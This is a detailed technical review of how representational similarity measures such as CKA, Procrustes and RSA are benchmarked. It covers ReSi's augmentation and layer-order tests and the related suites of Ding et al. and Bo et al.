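### How ReSi augments the training data

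Engineers augment training data to teach a network that certain changes to an input don't affect the answer. Test 5 is meant to show whether similarity measures can detect the resulting robustness. The type of augmentation depends on the domain:

- **Vision.** Random noise changes the value of every pixel.
- **Language.** The procedure replaces words with synonyms, deletes words, swaps them and inserts new ones. Preliminary experiments showed that BERT was hardly affected by milder changes such as typos, so Klabunde and colleagues chose this more aggressive method.
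- **Graphs.** A method called DropEdge removes a random share of the links, with a new selection in each pass through the training data.

| Models | Levels trained | Levels kept |
|---|---|---|
| Graph networks except P-GNN | 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% of links removed | 0%, 20%, 80% |
| BERT, MNLI | 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% of words altered | 0%, 25%, 100% |
| BERT, SST2 | The same | 0%, 100% |
| ALBERT, MNLI | The same | 0%, 100% |
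| Vision networks | Maximum noise variance of 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 | 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 |

P-GNN is missing because it locates each node by its distance from a set of reference nodes, and removing links would change those distances. ReSi does not implement the test for SmolLM2.

The exclusions are less clear for three other architectures. Klabunde and colleagues write that they left out both vision transformers because their groups did not separate by accuracy. The CIFAR-100 results omit them, but the ImageNet100 results include both. They also write that they excluded ALBERT on SST2 for the same reason, yet they print its scores, which range from 0.28 to 0.45 and average 0.35. Random scores would have the same average with two groups under group-by-group scoring, so these results contain no evidence that any measure can tell the groups apart.

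The vision groups also differ from the test's general description, in which every domain has a group trained on standard data. Klabunde and colleagues removed the noise-free group and one other to improve separation, so the vision test compares only different nonzero amounts of noise.

The remaining vision groups have partly similar training data, because the noise variance in each group can lie anywhere between zero and that group's maximum. If all values in that range are equally likely, half of the images in the middle group and a quarter of those in the noisiest group have a noise variance within the mildest group's range.

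### Which measures detect augmentation

| Measure | GraphSAGE, Flickr | BERT, MNLI | BERT, SST2 | ALBERT, MNLI | ResNet18, ImageNet100 | ResNet18, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Aligned cosine similarity | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
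| RSA | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| SVCCA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| RSM norm difference | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Magnitude difference | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Uniformity difference | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| *Average of random scores* | *0.22* | *0.22* | *0.35* | *0.35* | *0.22* | *0.22* |

For ResNet18 on ImageNet100, the augmentation test separates measures that tied at 1.00 on the shortcut test. RSA scores 0.98, linear regression 0.94, CKA 0.90 and Jaccard similarity 0.79. RSA does not keep its lead for VGG19 and ViT-B/32, where it scores 0.46 and 0.34 on the same dataset.

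Changing the dataset can reverse the order. Magnitude difference, concentricity difference, IMD and RTD all score 1.00 for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, but none of them scores above 0.57 on ImageNet100. Image size may be one reason. Most CIFAR-100 images are 32 pixels wide and ImageNet100 images are 224, so an object that fills the frame covers 49 times as many pixels on ImageNet100. A network can average out random noise over the extra pixels, so the same noise would do less damage on ImageNet100 and might change the overall size and spread of the representation less.

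Orthogonal Procrustes and aligned cosine similarity both score 0.71 for ResNet18 on ImageNet100, but on CIFAR-100 Procrustes scores 0.43 and aligned cosine similarity scores 0.98. After finding the best rotation, Procrustes sums squared distances, so inputs with large activations count for more, while aligned cosine similarity compares only directions and weights every input equally. ReSi also centres the representations for Procrustes but not for aligned cosine similarity. The published scores aren't enough to determine which of these differences causes the gap on CIFAR-100.

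Across the ten vision settings with convolutional networks (the ResNets and VGGs), aligned cosine similarity averages 0.87 and Jaccard similarity 0.86, compared with 0.74 for CKA and 0.64 for Orthogonal Procrustes. Jaccard similarity is steadier than aligned cosine similarity, with a lowest score of 0.72 compared with 0.50 (for VGG19 on CIFAR-100).

On graphs, the size of the dataset seems to matter more than the measure. Many measures reach 1.00 on OGBN-Arxiv, the largest of the three datasets, but the best score for GAT on Flickr is 0.62. Even on OGBN-Arxiv, Orthogonal Procrustes scores only 0.72 to 0.74, while the size-and-shape distance scores 1.00 for all three architectures. Unlike Orthogonal Procrustes, the size-and-shape distance takes account of the overall size of the activations, so that size must carry information about how many links the network lost in training. Other properties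 of the activations must carry it too, because CKA also ignores overall size and scores at least 0.99.

The measures perform worst in the language domain. For BERT on SST2, distance correlation has the highest AUPRC, 0.62, followed by CKA, RSA and SVCCA at 0.61. Random scores would average about 0.35, or 0.44 if ReSi ranked all pairs in a single list, so the best measures do only moderately well either way. Their conformity rates suggest that they mainly identified one of the two groups. A measure that placed one group perfectly and ranked every pair in the other below the outsiders would have an AUPRC of 0.58 and a conformity rate of 0.50, compared with 0.61 and 0.68 for CKA. One group of models may be much more varied than the other, as with the random labels in Test 3.

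Klabunde and colleagues conclude from this test that augmentation particularly affects the uniformity of BERT's representations (how evenly they spread out). Uniformity difference has the highest score for BERT on MNLI, 0.61, but on SST2 it scores 0.33, no better than random. The researchers call such findings preliminary, and only one dataset supports this one.

### Why augmentation is hard to detect on clean data

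ReSi takes the representations for Test 5 from unaltered test data. In the shortcut test, models from different groups give different answers because of the random dots. The models in Test 5 do not disagree in this way on clean photographs, because all of them have learned to classify such images and the groups differ mainly in how well they cope with noise.

He, Williams and Harvey (2026), in *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, point out that the usual account of augmentation is about how networks represent the altered inputs. Augmentation teaches a network to represent an image and its noisy version in nearly the same way, but this does not determine how the network arranges clean images relative to one another. Test 5 therefore measures a side effect of augmentation more than robustness itself. Comparing representations of noisy images would test robustness more directly.

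Training with noise does change how a model represents clean images. He and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 from the same seed with different amounts of noise, and compared their representations of 10,000 clean images using the same angle as ReSi's angular shape metric. As the noise increased, the representations moved along a smooth path. A linear regression could predict how much noise a model had been trained with from its representations of clean images alone. Both results depended on first rotating the representations onto each other, even though the models had started from identical weights.

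To judge the size of the effect, He and colleagues repeated the comparison with three seeds, for a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. They added noise to a square patch of each image, varying the patch size and noise strength. Small patches with weak noise changed the last hidden layer's representation about as much as changing the seed did, while large patches with strong noise changed it more.

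This matters for Test 5 because models in the same group differ only in seed, while models in different groups differ in both seed and augmentation. Suppose changing the seed moves a representation by a distance s, augmentation moves it by a distance a, and the two movements are at right angles. Two models from different groups are then √(s² + a²) apart. If a equals s, they are 41% further apart than two models from the same group, which should be easy to detect. If a is a third of s, the difference is only 5%, and ordinary variation between seeds could hide it. Weak augmentation can therefore produce low scores even for a measure that responds correctly to every change in the representation.

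### Do the tests reward measures for detecting accuracy?

Klabunde and colleagues checked the accuracies in both tests because the assumed grouping is valid only if the training conditions changed the models. A network may ignore a shortcut that is right only a quarter of the time, and a measure would then score lower for correctly rating two groups as similar. ALBERT on SST2 shows that this can happen. Its two groups had similar accuracies, and no measure clearly distinguished them.

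However, accuracy alone may then be enough to identify the groups. Suppose the models in three groups have accuracies within one percentage point of 80%, 70% and 55%. Two models from the same group differ by at most 2 points, and two from different groups by at least 8. A measure that ignored the representations and returned only the difference in accuracy would have a perfect AUPRC of 1.00. A measure can therefore get a perfect score without detecting which features a model uses. It may instead respond to something that accompanies lower accuracy in general, such as less distinct classes.

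The results suggest that the measures are not simply detecting accuracy. A measure that did so should do well in Tests 3, 4 and 5, because the groups in all three were selected for separate accuracies. CKA scores 1.00, 1.00 and 0.90 on these tests for ResNet18 on ImageNet100, but 0.45, 1.00 and 0.45 for the same architecture on CIFAR-100. Magnitude difference, by contrast, has perfect scores for ResNet18 with random labels on both datasets, but scores only 0.37 with shortcuts on ImageNet100.

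*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports that, on ImageNet1k, measures of global geometry scored representations as more similar for images on which models disagreed than for images on which they agreed. This is another reason to doubt that similarity scores simply reflect model outputs, so inferring from a high score that two networks behave alike is risky.

Selecting by accuracy also removes some of the most informative comparisons. He and colleagues note that many different augmentation settings lead to nearly the same accuracy, which can hide real differences in how models represent the world. ReSi's vision transformers may be an example. The description of their exclusion implies that the accuracy check failed for the ImageNet100 models too. If so, the measures could still distinguish many of these models. For ViT-L/32, the size-and-shape distance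 scores 0.91 and Jaccard similarity 0.81. However, both transformers are missing only from the CIFAR-100 results, so the check may have failed only there.

Researchers can also define groups without using accuracy. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) tests how well similarity measures separate families of models and finds that RSA does this best. RSA and a soft matching of neurons also reliably distinguish supervised from unsupervised versions of the same architecture. But model families differ in many ways at once, so this test gives even less information about which difference a measure has detected.

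A stricter shortcut test could keep accuracy equal across groups. One group could train with coloured dots and another with, for example, coloured borders. Both clues would be equally reliable, and the strength of each would be adjusted until the two groups lost the same amount of accuracy on random clues. Accuracy would then no longer distinguish the groups, so a measure could succeed only by detecting that the models relied on different features.

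## Do similarity scores fall with distance between layers?

Test 6 compares layers within a single network and uses their order as the standard for judging similarity measures, so unlike Tests 3 to 5, it needs no special training conditions. Each layer transforms the previous layer's representation, so distant layers are separated by more transformations than neighbouring ones. Klabunde and colleagues therefore require similarity to fall as the distance between layers grows.

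### The nested-pair rule

Write m(i, l) for the similarity between layers i and l of one network. For any layers in the order i ≤ j < k ≤ l, a measure must satisfy

m(i, l) ≤ m(j, k).

The rule is that a pair of layers must not score as more similar than a pair that lies inside it. The two pairs can share a layer; for example, 1–3 lies inside 1–4. The rule does not apply to 1–2 and 3–5, because neither lies inside the other. A measure therefore loses no points under this rule if the network changes its representation more in some layers than in others.

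Five layers form ten pairs. The pair 1–5 contains the nine others, 1–4 and 2–5 contain five each, and the three pairs that are two steps apart contain two each. Pairs of neighbouring layers contain no smaller pair. The total is 9 + 10 + 6 = 25 comparisons. The formula also includes ten comparisons of a pair with itself, which no measure can fail.

Suppose an imaginary measure gives these similarities:

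| | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Layer 1** | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| **Layer 2** | | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| **Layer 3** | | | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| **Layer 4** | | | | 0.80 |

The pair 2–3 scores 0.85, higher than the 0.40 for the pair 1–4 that contains it, as the rule requires. The pair 3–4 also scores higher than 2–5, at 0.60 against 0.55. The measure passes 22 of the 25 comparisons. It fails the other three because it scores layer 5 as more similar than layer 4 to each of the first three layers. For example, 1–5 scores 0.45 and 1–4 scores 0.40.

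### How a small mistake becomes a low score

ReSi scores Test 6 by conformity rate and by the Spearman correlation between similarity and layer distance. It describes the correlation as covering all pairs of layers at once, but the published numbers do not fit that description. Among five layers, many pairs share the same distance: four are one step apart, three are two steps apart and two are three steps apart. Similarity scores hardly ever tie in the same way, and without such ties even a perfect measure could reach only 0.95. ReSi reports 1.00 for many measures on graph networks with five layers.

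The numbers do fit a calculation that starts from each layer in turn. It takes the layers on one side of the starting layer, correlates their similarity to it with their distance from it, and averages the results over all lists of at least two layers. The conformity rate seems to count only comparisons in which the two pairs share a layer, which is 20 of the 25. (The other five follow from these. If 1–4 is no more similar than 1–3, and 1–3 no more similar than 2–3, then 1–4 is no more similar than 2–3.)

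In the example, the forward lists from layers 1, 2 and 3 each have layers 4 and 5 in the wrong order, which gives correlations of 0.8, 0.5 and −1. The three backward lists are in the right order, so each has a correlation of 1. The average is therefore (0.8 + 0.5 − 1 + 3) / 6 = 0.55, and the conformity rate is 17/20, or 0.85. Seven measures have these two scores for ResNet18 on ImageNet100, including Orthogonal Procrustes and Jaccard similarity. With six layers, the same mistake would give 0.65 and 0.90, which are the scores of Orthogonal Procrustes for ResNet34 and ResNet101.

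A correlation of 0.55 can therefore come from one misplaced layer. If all ten pairs in the example formed a single list, the correlation would be 0.81. Averaging gives a two-layer list as much weight as a four-layer list, although a two-layer list can only score 1 or −1.

### An earlier test: matching layers across networks

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed a related check in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, which introduced CKA as a way to compare networks. If two networks have the same architecture but different random starting weights, each layer of the first should be most similar to the layer in the same position in the second. They trained ten networks and counted how often each measure identified the correct layer.

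| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 74–96% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 37–84% |
| SVCCA (average correlation) | 9.9% | 76–90% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87–96% |

The ranges for transformers cover four points within a layer where the researchers read out the representation. There were nine layers to choose from in the convolutional networks, so PWCCA, the weighted average of canonical correlations, did no better than guessing on those networks.

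Kornblith and colleagues compare separately trained networks, so a measure must be robust to the differences that a new seed causes, but it only has to rank the right layer first. Test 6 uses a single network and checks the order of all the layers. A measure can do well on it and still be useless for comparing networks. For example, Frances Ding and colleagues found in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) that a new random initialization affects PWCCA more than a large change in depth does. Test 6 cannot detect this weakness, because both layers always come from the same training run.

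### Choosing the layers

Transformers and ResNets consist of blocks with skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. Information can therefore bypass the layers inside a block. A layer inside a block may lack information that both earlier and later layers have, so those layers could rightly be more similar to each other than to it. Kornblith and colleagues saw this in a 62-layer ResNet, where representations taken after the addition resembled one another but those from inside the blocks did not. Klabunde and colleagues avoid the problem by taking representations only after complete blocks.

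For vision and language, the researchers reused the ten models from Tests 1 and 2. In BERT and ALBERT, they compared the embedding layer and all twelve blocks, and these thirteen layers give 1,287 informative comparisons under the nested-pair rule. The graph networks from the earlier tests had at most two layers before the classifier, which form only one pair, so there was no second pair to compare it with. The researchers therefore trained five new networks, each with five inner layers, for every combination of graph architecture and dataset. They stopped at five layers because accuracy began to fall sharply in deeper networks.

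### Which measures put the layers in order

The table gives the Spearman correlations for nine measures, averaged over the models in each setting:

| Measure | GraphSAGE, Flickr | GAT, Flickr | BERT, SST2 | ResNet18, ImageNet100 | ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | VGG19, ImageNet100 | VGG19, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.55 | – |
| Eigenspace overlap | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
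| GULP | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| CKA | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Distance correlation | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| RSA | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Concentricity difference | −0.27 | 0.24 | 0.96 | −0.78 | −0.40 | −0.27 | −0.35 |

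PWCCA orders the layers of GraphSAGE and BERT perfectly but scores only 0.11 for ResNet18 on ImageNet100, where distance correlation and RSA reach 0.97. The low score exaggerates the failure, since PWCCA still gets 82% of the comparisons right. Its mistakes evidently fall in the short lists, where each mistake lowers the score most.

The other vision results do not support a general rule that PWCCA suits transformers and distance correlation suits convolutional networks. PWCCA scores 1.00 for ResNet101 on both datasets, but for VGG11 it scores 0.32 on ImageNet100 and 1.00 on CIFAR-100. Distance correlation, RSA and CKA all score 0.07 for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, where eigenspace overlap scores 1.00. Eigenspace overlap has the highest average over the fourteen vision settings, 0.89, but it scores 0.06 for VGG19 on CIFAR-100 and 0.16 for SmolLM2 on SST2.

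The results are more consistent on graphs. Eigenspace overlap and the two neighbourhood measures (Jaccard similarity and rank similarity) never score below 0.92. GAT on Flickr is the hardest case for most other measures. But success at ordering layers does not guarantee success on other tasks. For GraphSAGE on Flickr, eigenspace overlap and GULP score 1.00 at ordering layers but did poorly on the shortcut test.

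For some networks, almost every measure gets a perfect score. On ImageNet100, 21 of the 24 measures score 1.00 for ViT-L/32, including magnitude difference, which compares only the lengths of the average rows. A measure can score 1.00 by tracking a single number that rises or falls steadily with depth. If the average row has a length of 2, 3, 5 and 9 in four successive layers, the difference in length between any two layers is always greater than the difference between a closer pair within that span. A perfect score on such a network is therefore weak evidence that a measure compares the finer structure of two representations well.

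### The problem of convolutional layers

For each image, the inner layers of ResNets and VGGs produce a grid of positions rather than a single row of numbers. Each position has one value per channel, and a channel is a feature that the layer detects anywhere in the image. The grids don't affect the other five tests, because the networks average over all positions before the classifier. Test 6 also uses earlier layers, so Klabunde and colleagues had to convert those layers' grids into ordinary matrices.

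They used at most the last six layers and only those that had reduced the image's width and height at least eightfold. On ImageNet100, the grids then measure at most 28 by 28, and averaging neighbouring positions shrinks them to 7 by 7. What happened next depended on the measure:

- **Folding.** By default, all 49 positions of an image go into one long row. A layer with 512 channels then has 512 × 49 = 25,088 columns.
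- **Subsampling.** If a measure needs more rows than columns, or would take too long, each position becomes a row of its own. The researchers then keep every 49th row, which brings the number of rows back to the number of images.
- **Averaging.** When one of the two layers is the last hidden layer, which has no positions, they average the other layer over all its positions.

Measures based on canonical correlation need some such workaround because they cannot distinguish between full-rank representations once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. A folded layer has 25,088 columns, while ImageNet100 has only 5,000 test images. But subsampling discards a lot of data. If the 49 rows for each image are stored together, as they usually are, taking every 49th row keeps only one position from each image, such as the top left corner, and it is the same position every time.

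The paper does not list which measures received which treatment, but the running times provide some evidence. CKA took about 149 times as long per comparison on ResNet101, which has grids, as on ViT-L/32, which does not. Distance correlation took about 17 times as long. These ratios suggest that both measures ran on the very wide folded matrices. For each of the seven measures that tie at 0.55 on ResNet18, the ratio is about 2.5 or less, which suggests subsampling. This evidence is rough because the times are averages over all tests and the computers varied.

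If this reading is right, the workaround may have caused the tie. A subsampled measure compares two inner layers at a single position, but compares an inner layer with the last hidden layer using averages over the whole image. The averages could easily be more alike than the single positions. The last layer would then appear closer to the early layers than the second-last layer does, which is the mistake in the invented example. But a similar mix-up between the first two layers would produce the same scores, and telling the two apart would require the raw similarities. Eigenspace overlap also complicates the explanation, because its running times look like those of a subsampled measure but it scores 0.88.

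Klabunde and colleagues call the procedure suboptimal and attribute it to the limitations of the measures. This is partly fair, since anyone who wants to use PWCCA on a convolutional layer faces the same difficulty. But a researcher who handles the grids differently could get a different ranking, so the ResNet and VGG scores depend on both the measure and the workaround.

### Does similarity really fall with depth?

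Layers separated by more transformations are not necessarily less similar. Suppose the second layer of a network doubles one neuron's activations and the third halves them. Layers 1 and 3 are then identical, and layer 2 differs from both. A correct measure would score the pair 1–3 higher than both 1–2 and 2–3. This would be two violations of the rule that scores fall with distance between layers.

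Kornblith and colleagues describe real networks in which similarity does not fall steadily with distance. They made a convolutional network deeper by repeating its layers up to eight times. In the deepest version, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one according to CKA. As a check that didn't rely on a similarity measure, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's representation, and accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. Among layers like these, true similarities are nearly equal, so small fluctuations can decide which pair scores higher.

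They found a different pattern in transformers, whose layers alternate between two operations. Attention combines information from different words, and a feed-forward step processes each word separately. The outputs of attention layers were more similar to each other than to the outputs of the feed-forward layers next to them. ReSi avoids this pattern by comparing only complete blocks, which contain both operations.

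Some evidence also supports the premise. In the shallower networks that Kornblith and colleagues tested, the simple classifier's accuracy rose from layer to layer, which suggests that the representations kept changing in one direction. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) reports that layers at corresponding depths in different language models tend to share properties that layers at other depths lack, mainly in which inputs are near neighbours. Representations therefore seem to differ recognizably with depth. Unlike the classifier results, however, this finding relies on similarity measures, so using it to justify a test of such measures is partly circular.

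Test 6 has no check like the accuracy checks in Tests 3 to 5. Klabunde and colleagues assume that similarity should fall with distance between layers in every network. This is easy to accept for ViT-L/32 on ImageNet100, where very different measures agree on the order of the layers. It is harder to judge for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, where eigenspace overlap scores 1.00 and CKA scores 0.07. CKA may have failed to detect a steady change, or it may have correctly detected that the later layers partly reverse what the earlier ones did. Training a classifier on each layer of these public models would show whether task-relevant information builds up steadily, although other aspects of the representation could still change and then change back.

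## Two other suites: Ding et al. and Bo et al.

ReSi's prediction tests compare models that differ only in seed, and most of the resulting correlations are low. Two other suites also grade similarity measures against behaviour, but they include representations that differ much more. Frances Ding, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Jacob Steinhardt introduced the older suite in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021). Yiqing Bo and colleagues posted *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* in November 2024 and revised it in September 2025. Both groups favour Orthogonal Procrustes, which is not among the measures that Klabunde and colleagues recommend for tracking differences in output.

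### What Ding and colleagues tested

Ding et al. evaluate similarity measures by sensitivity and specificity, two criteria also used for medical tests. A measure should respond to changes in a representation that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity). Ding et al. concentrate on CKA, PWCCA and Orthogonal Procrustes.

As a first check of sensitivity, Ding et al. deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with those that explained the least variance. They recorded the point at which, by each measure, the damaged representation was further from the original than the representation from a model trained with another seed. They also trained a simple classifier on the damaged representation to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%.

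| Measure | Components deleted before the change stands out | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the damage until the classifier had lost more than half of its accuracy above chance. PWCCA does best here, but it is weak on specificity because its score changes so much with a new random seed.

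The full benchmark replaces these checks with correlations:

1. Collect representations that differ in some respect, such as layer or seed.
2. Take the one with the highest accuracy on a chosen task as the reference.
3. For every other representation, compute its distance from the reference and the gap in accuracy.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the distances and the gaps.

ReSi compares all pairs of models instead. Ding and colleagues chose an accurate reference because inaccurate models may make different mistakes. Two such models could have the same accuracy but very different representations, which would lower the correlation even for a good measure.

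The table gives the Spearman correlations, averaged over layers where the task uses several.

| Models | What differs | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Pretraining seed, layer | Matching questions to answers (QNLI) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT | Pretraining seed, layer | Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT | Pretraining seed, deleted components | Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
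| BERT | Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs (HANS) | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT | Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonym stress test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| BERT | Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical stress test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-14 | Training seed, layer | CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| ResNet-14 | Training seed, layer | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
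| ResNet-14 | Training seed | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |

PWCCA is missing for ResNet-14 because there were fewer images than neurons.

On the six language tasks, Procrustes comes first once and second five times. CKA leads on three and PWCCA on two, but each falls well behind on others. Ding and colleagues therefore recommend Procrustes for its consistency. This makes it a safe choice but not a clearly better measure, since its average over the language tasks is 0.58, only slightly higher than CKA's 0.56 and PWCCA's 0.54.

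The correlations depend much more on the task than on the measure. They are highest in BERT when the representations come from different layers or have lost components, and close to zero for ResNets that differ only in seed. Those ResNets averaged 90.2% accuracy on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Their correlations of 0.06 are close to the averages in ReSi's accuracy test for vision.

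Changing only the seed can sometimes make models differ enough for the measures to detect it, as in the HANS task. HANS contains sentence pairs that test whether a model relies on shared words. "The judge thanked the clerk" does not imply "The clerk thanked the judge", but a model that only looks for overlapping words will get this wrong. The 100 BERT models in this task started from the same pretrained weights and performed similarly on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures partly tracked these differences using only the models' representations of ordinary sentences.

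Correlations on HANS depended heavily on the choice of layer. CKA's correlation fell from 0.66 at layer 7 to 0.19 at layer 12, the last layer, while Procrustes' fell from 0.65 to 0.47. This is further evidence that ReSi's prediction tests may miss signals in earlier layers.

### The hardest task: different pretraining and fine-tuning seeds

The antonym stress test checks whether a model recognizes that replacing a word with its opposite creates a contradiction, and the numerical stress test requires reasoning about quantities. The models are a smaller version of BERT with eight layers of 512 neurons. Ding and colleagues took ten copies pretrained with different seeds and fine-tuned each one ten times on MNLI, which gave 100 models. They offer the two tests as a challenge for future measures, and researchers were still testing new measures on them in 2026.

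For each stress test and each layer, the most accurate of the 100 models is the reference. A measure has to place the other models further from it the less accurate they are on the stress test. These are the Spearman correlations by layer:

| Layer | Antonym: Procrustes | Antonym: CKA | Antonym: PWCCA | Numerical: Procrustes | Numerical: CKA | Numerical: PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
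| 2 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.13 | −0.05 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.26 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

No layer works well for both tests. For Procrustes, layer 8 has the lowest correlation on the antonym test and the highest on the numerical one.

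The antonym correlations for Procrustes are significant at seven of the eight layers under the usual test, which assumes that the 100 models are independent. But the models share only ten pretraining seeds. If the pretraining seed explained most of the variation, there would be closer to ten independent models, and a correlation would have to reach about 0.55 to be significant at the 5% level, which is well above any of these correlations.

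Ding and colleagues suggest that the scores were low because accuracy varied less than on HANS, and because it may be harder for a measure to account for both kinds of seed at once. The second reason is plausible given the task's design. Nine of the other 99 models share the reference's pretrained weights, so their representations are probably the closest to the reference's, whatever their accuracy. The remaining 90 also differ from it because of pretraining, and many of those differences may have nothing to do with antonyms or numbers. The HANS models all had the same pretrained weights, so they had no such differences.

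### How Bo and colleagues compared measures with behaviour

Bo and colleagues start from a similar premise, that differences in behaviour should show up as differences in representation. They tested eight measures on image models:

| Measure | How it scores two representations | Closest measure in ReSi |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | Distance that remains after the best rotation | Orthogonal Procrustes |
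| Linear CKA | Cosine between two tables of dot products | CKA |
| RSA | Rank correlation between two tables of correlations | RSA |
| CCA | Plain average of canonical correlations | SVCCA |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Share of nearest neighbours in common | Jaccard similarity |
| Linear predictivity | How well a linear map from one network predicts the other's neurons on new images | Linear regression |
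| Semi-matching | Average correlation between each neuron and its best partner | Soft correlation match |
| Soft-matching | Distance after spreading each neuron's weight over several partners | Permutation Procrustes |

The trained models all learned from ImageNet photographs, either by classifying them or without labels. Seven are convolutional networks, including AlexNet, VGG16 and several relatives of ResNet, and three are transformers or hybrids. The researchers also included AlexNet, a ResNet, a vision transformer and a Swin transformer with random, untrained weights. The paper's first version reports 19 models. That total would fit if two layers of the same transformer count as two models, giving 13 trained and six untrained entries.

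Bo and colleagues measured behaviour by training a new linear classifier on each representation and comparing the classifiers' answers on held-out images. A new classifier can use any information in a representation, but the network may use only part of it. Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024), in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, disabled groups of neurons and found that every measure they tested tracked the loss of decodable information better than the loss of network performance. On average, Procrustes and CKA beat measures based on regularized CCA, but by a smaller margin when the target was the network's own performance.

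The revised version uses 20 image datasets. Seventeen contain everyday categories such as dogs, cars and chairs, mostly in altered forms such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. The other three, added in the revision, require classifying textures, flowers and faces. Nine behavioural scores compare two models' answers:

- One correlates the probabilities that the models assign to each class.
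- Three compare confusion matrices, which record how often a model mistakes one class for another.
- Five compare which images each model gets right.

Cohen's κ, for example, corrects for chance agreement. If two models are each right on 80% of images and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they match on 68%. If they actually match on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

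Bo and colleagues report that the behavioural scores correlate with one another much more than the similarity measures do, with averages of 0.85 and 0.58. Part of this correlation follows from how two of the scores are defined. The Hamming distance counts the images that only one of the two models gets right, and the agreement score equals 1 minus twice that count divided by the number of images. On a given dataset, these two scores therefore always put pairs of models in the same order.

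### Separating groups and agreeing with behaviour

To find out how well a measure separates trained from untrained models, Bo and colleagues use a statistic called d′ (d-prime). Let A be the similarity scores of pairs of trained models, and B the scores of pairs in which one model is trained and the other is not. Then

d′ = (mean of A − mean of B) / √((variance of A + variance of B) / 2).

If pairs of trained models average 0.7, mixed pairs average 0.4, and both sets have a standard deviation of 0.1, d′ is 3. If both sets are normally distributed with equal spread, a random pair from A scores higher than a random pair from B more than 99% of the time when d′ is 3.73, and about 65% of the time when d′ is 0.55. For architectures, A contains pairs of convolutional networks, and B contains pairs of one convolutional network and one transformer.

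The researchers also correlated each measure's scores for all pairs of models with the average of the nine behavioural scores. They give these results in the text of their two versions:

| Result | Measure | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained or untrained (d′) | Procrustes | 3.70 | 3.73 |
| | CCA | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| | Linear predictivity | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Convolutional or transformer (d′) | Soft-matching | 1.6 | 1.61 |
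| Correlation with behaviour | Procrustes | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| | Linear CKA | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| | RSA | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| | Linear predictivity | 0.26 | 0.30 |
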